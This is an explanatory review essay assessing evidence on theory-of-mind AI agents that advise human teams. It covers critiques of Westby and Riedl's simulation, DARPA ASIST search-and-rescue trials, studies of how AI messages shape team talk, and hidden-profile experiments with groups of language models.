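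The random messages are also a weak baseline. The agents drew them from everything their person had sent or received, and the neighbour already knew much of it. A person's own messages had already gone to all of their neighbours, and the neighbour knew what they had written themselves, so only messages from a third person could be new. Those make up about a third of the record for someone with two neighbours and none of it for someone with one. An agent that picked at random among messages from third people would need no model of anyone's beliefs, and it might close some of the gap. Westby and Riedl argue that the intervention would be impossible without their model, but they did not try this simpler rule.

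Every figure higher than 66.2% measures the accuracy of the agents' answers, not the people's. Brookings reported that the simulated interventions "improved human team performance by 16%", but that is the difference between the people's 66.2% and the agents' 82.1%. Eleven of those 16 percentage points were there before the agents sent anything, because the agents started out more accurate than the people.

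The simulation isn't a close stand-in for people, either. Westby and Riedl used the most accurate weights, which they selected on these same conversations, instead of the weights that best fit people. After the intervention, the agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts only 70.0% of the time. Starting from the best-fitting agents would have better shown how people might respond, although even those agents were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the people.

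The biggest difference between the agents and people is probably attention. The agents take in every message and have no trouble with four partners, whereas people did worst with four. Because each agent writes to every neighbour, a person with four partners would get four messages on top of the dozen they were already struggling to use.

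## Later tests with live teams and language models

Nobody appears to have published a test in which Westby and Riedl's own agent advises a live team. The closest trials come from DARPA's programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), in which other researchers built agents with a similar aim and had them work with real players. DARPA's programme page, *ASIST*, describes agents that would infer what their human partners want and know, predict what they will need, and help them as a teammate would. The timeline in Elliott and Sandberg's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2021) has three phases between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years.

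Six groups built agents, one of them at Charles River Analytics, which gave Riedl a subcontract. The players' main task was a search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft.

### Inferring what live players believe

In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) recorded 64 three-person teams on two 15-minute missions in a virtual building. The agents only observed the teams. A medic could save a regular victim alone for 10 points, but saving a critical victim, worth 50, required all three players.

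Freeman and colleagues gave each player a map showing a different part of the building. Players could put down numbered blocks as signals, but one player in each team had a legend with two of the meanings swapped, so a block that meant "no victim here" to two players meant "regular victim here" to the third. The researchers could then check the agents' inferences against what they had told each player. Westby and Riedl could not check their Alter Models this way, because they knew only what people wrote and how they finally answered.

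The agents and a few human observers took four tests on 24 missions that were not in the agents' training data. They predicted the team's final score and inferred which map each player had and what the blocks meant to each player. They also predicted whether the player with the swapped legend would enter a room that a teammate had marked.

The observers beat every agent on all four tests, scoring an average of 0.47 above guessing, compared with 0.35 for the agents. According to the abstract, every agent beat chance, but the results section limits this to "nearly all cases". The agents were furthest behind the observers on the two tests involving the swapped legend, which most clearly require an understanding of false beliefs.

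Part of the gap may come from what each side could observe. The people watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents mainly used a stream of game data. Each test also had only two or three human observers, so 0.47 is a rough estimate of human ability. Even so, the agents had trouble detecting false beliefs, although their evidence was far richer than the coded chat messages in Westby and Riedl's study.

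### Advising live teams

In the programme's third study, the agents could send advice during the mission. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes an adviser that used the Bayesian theory of mind of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. It maintained probabilities for features of the team, such as coordination and motivation, and chose the message with the largest expected improvement in those features. Its inputs came from other researchers' software and included the players' scores on the Eyes test. It had no model of the building, the victims or the task.

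The adviser could send seven kinds of message, each at most once per mission. For example, it could congratulate a player for moving a victim to the treatment area, or point out that someone had ignored a teammate's requests. Unlike Westby and Riedl's agent, it didn't relay facts from one player to another.

Thirteen teams worked with this adviser. They had the lowest mission scores of all the groups in the study and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. They scored highest on collective effort, above even the teams with a human adviser. This result is less impressive because Pynadath and colleagues had built the agent on the assumption that encouraging people would raise that measure.

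They offer three explanations for the poor scores. Their teams had generally done worse on tests of game skill before the missions, the agent intervened less than any other adviser, and it chose its messages without any information about the task. They also set the links in the agent's model by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

Across the programme's experiments, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with no adviser. Useful advice may be hard for anyone to give during a fast mission, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A theory-of-mind agent could therefore match a human adviser in these experiments and still not help the team much.

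The effects of individual messages are unclear too. After the agent pointed out ignored requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions, but 18 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. After it suggested helping a player with many unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only two of 20 missions. Requests might pile up as a mission goes on, so to know whether the suggestion did any harm, we would need similar missions in which the agent stayed silent.

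In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) re-examined whether this adviser had been given weaker teams. Pynadath is also a co-author, so two of the agent's developers took part. The researchers sorted 222 missions from 111 teams into eight clusters by what the players talked about, and ranked the clusters by average score. Thirteen of the adviser's 28 missions fell into the three lowest clusters, compared with five of 28 for teams with no adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the teams, not the advice, explain the difference.

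Their evidence can't establish that, because they sorted the teams by conversations held while the adviser was active. If the adviser's messages made a team's conversation worse, that team would also end up in a lower cluster. The skill tests in the 2023 paper are better evidence of which players were weaker, since people took them before meeting the adviser.

The reanalysis also found that teams moved to a higher cluster after 32.5% of this adviser's interventions and to a lower one after 20%, the best balance of any adviser. But the counts are small, about 26 moves up and 16 down, and teams that start near the bottom have more room to rise.

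The content of the advisers' messages seems to have mattered. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages of all six agents by content and compared them with scores on the second mission. Teams scored higher when a larger share of the messages they received gave useful information (r = 0.32) or an update on the mission (r = 0.25), and lower when a larger share was motivational (r = −0.24). About 30% of all messages were motivational, and one team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Only 3% of all messages shared information.

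This is encouraging for an agent that passes on facts, as Westby and Riedl's would. But Williams and colleagues did not separate the effect of a message from the effect of the agent that sent it. If an agent that mostly cheered people on happened to get weaker players, the same correlations would appear even if the cheering had no effect.

DARPA's fourth study moved to bomb disposal. According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), the design paired teams of three with one of two AI advisers. No final comparison of how much the advisers improved teams' scores appears to be public. The closest substitute is an assessment in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), which puts the programme's data at 1,160 games. In it, Adam Fouse of Aptima, which ran the evaluations with Arizona State University, discussed the ability that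 Westby and Riedl simulated. He said that AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time "was a bit limited".

### How an AI's messages change the conversation

Even an agent that picks good messages may change what people say to one another afterwards. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in two randomized experiments, reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. The work drew on the same US Army grant as the AAAI paper.

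In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers secretly instructed it to be either warm or formal, which changed its vocabulary. For example, "sorry" was common in the warm version and rare in the formal one. Each person then talked about the task with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

Each time someone spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that they had seen from their own version of ChatGPT, compared with 2.79 words that someone in the other group had seen (p = 0.0185). This comparison accounts for words that anyone would use when talking about complaints. The remaining effect is small, about one extra word for every five times a person spoke, but it lasted after the AI was no longer present.

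The second experiment is closer to Westby and Riedl's setting. Twenty teams, with 69 people in all, spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed times. The researchers varied whether its hints were helpful and whether its voice sounded human or robotic.

After the assistant mentioned a part of the puzzle, teams talked about that part significantly more than at other times (p < 0.001). They also became somewhat more likely to use the assistant's terms. Most people did not consider the assistant a team member. Unhelpful hints also affected teams, although the teams resisted the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle while adopting its terms for minor ones.

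Riedl and colleagues also report that the assistant affected how well members agreed on a strategy, but this result is less reliable. The test treats the 69 people as independent, although they worked in only 20 teams. The reported F of 5.5 would also give a p-value of about 0.002, not the 0.041 in the paper. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the experiments show that what an AI says, when it speaks and how it sounds can affect people, but not how teams with and without AI differ.

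The effect on attention is a problem for Westby and Riedl's counterfactual simulation, which left everything that people had written unchanged. In a live chat, a message about the lion gang would probably make people talk more about it. Someone might then mention a clue they had kept to themselves, and the simulated 82.1% would understate the benefit. But an agent with the wrong suspect could also draw the whole team's attention to that suspect. The simulation can't show which would happen more often.

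Westby, Riedl and two colleagues used the same combination of voices and hints in *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023). They found that helpful hints affected performance, but the type of voice made no significant difference. Westby's dissertation moves from small teams to the future of work.

### People who work with an AI that has useful information

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues tested AI help on a hidden profile task with 81 live teams. The 215 participants, mostly students, had up to 30 minutes to choose the best candidate for a pilot job. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a ChatGPT-based assistant called Alex that had all the facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts.

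Teams with Alex chose more accurately than the all-human teams when Alex had all the facts, but not when it had only some. When it had only some, people often distrusted what it told them, partly because nobody else in the team could confirm it. These teams also had one fewer person, which may have affected the comparison.

An assistant with every fact has little need for theory of mind, because it can tell everyone the answer. Westby and Riedl's agents would be closer to the less successful version, since each has only its own person's clues and messages. Trust might be less of a problem for their agents, because they relay what teammates have written, which people could check with the original sender. But in the simulation, the recipients were agents that accepted every message.

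People's own theory of mind may affect how much they benefit from AI. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. Performance was 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 23 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Less able users gained the most. These figures compare people who had AI with people who worked alone, so they don't show that a person and a model together did better than the model would have alone.

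People with better theory of mind did better with the AI but not on their own. This suggests that theory of mind isn't only a sign of general ability, which should have predicted success in both cases. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with how well a user was taking the AI's perspective at that moment, which suggests that Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind at least partly from the conversation, as the AAAI paper did. Their public summary doesn't give the exact measure or the size of the effect, so it is unclear how much theory of mind matters in practice.

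### Groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies teams made up entirely of AI agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents who all react in the same way will overshoot. If the total is 20 too high and each of ten agents lowers its guess by 5, the total falls by 50 and is now 30 too low. If they all then add 5, they are back where they started. For the group to succeed, some agents need to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

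Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona. The third kept the rules and personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The second and third conditions differ only in that instruction, so comparing them isolates the effect of the theory-of-mind prompt.

The prompt changed how the agents coordinated. Riedl measured how much information three agents' current guesses gave about the group's next error. The guesses gave practically none with only the rules or with personas, but became informative with the extra instruction (p < 0.0001), so the agents' behaviour had become more connected. The agents also settled into more distinct roles.

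But success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then tested for an indirect effect, in which the prompt increases synergy and synergy increases success. Synergy here means information about what happens next that agents provide jointly but not individually. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, or about 3 percentage points of success (p = 0.053).

This is weak evidence that the prompt helped. In Riedl's separate regression, synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents have in common. An indirect effect can also be interpreted as causal only if nothing else raises both synergy and success. Riedl acknowledges that synergy develops alongside performance, which makes it hard to tell which causes which.

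Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed signs of coordination in similar tests. The smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to escape the cycle of overshooting, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what to do. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and nobody appears to have repeated the guessing game with the newer ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current models would coordinate.

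Newer evidence comes from hidden profile tasks, which are also closer to the art heist because the agents can talk. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks that they built. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, compared with only 30.1% after discussion for groups whose members each had some of the facts.

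To find out why, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what others have said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts they had, but they didn't mention enough of them to each other. This matters for Westby and Riedl's message-choice rule, which only passes on what someone has already said. The summarising agent has the same limitation, and for GPT-4.1 it helped much less than getting everyone to share their facts. Revealing everything at the start worked best for both language models, and it requires no model of anyone's beliefs. It might work less well for people, who can read only so much in five minutes,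 but it is an obvious rule to compare with a theory-of-mind agent.

The failure involves more than an inability to represent beliefs. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Nikhil Prakash, Riedl and colleagues traced the internal steps by which a language model works out what characters in short stories believe. A model may be able to do this when asked about a character but not use the ability when deciding what to tell a teammate.

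In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap with a prompt similar to Riedl's, telling agents to consider each other's mental states when communicating and acting. On HiddenBench, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 67.4 to 75.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. Even without the prompt, both newer models did about as well as the best of the 15 models that Li and colleagues had tested, which reached 67.1%.

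These gains of nearly eight points are better evidence than Riedl's that such a prompt can improve results and not just coordination. But on HiddenBench, Ruan and colleagues compared it only with the ordinary instructions, so a general prompt to think more carefully might also have helped. They compared both kinds of prompt in a different test, in which a model has to help a user with a mistaken belief. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5 when told to consider the user's mental state and 26.0 when told to reason step by step.
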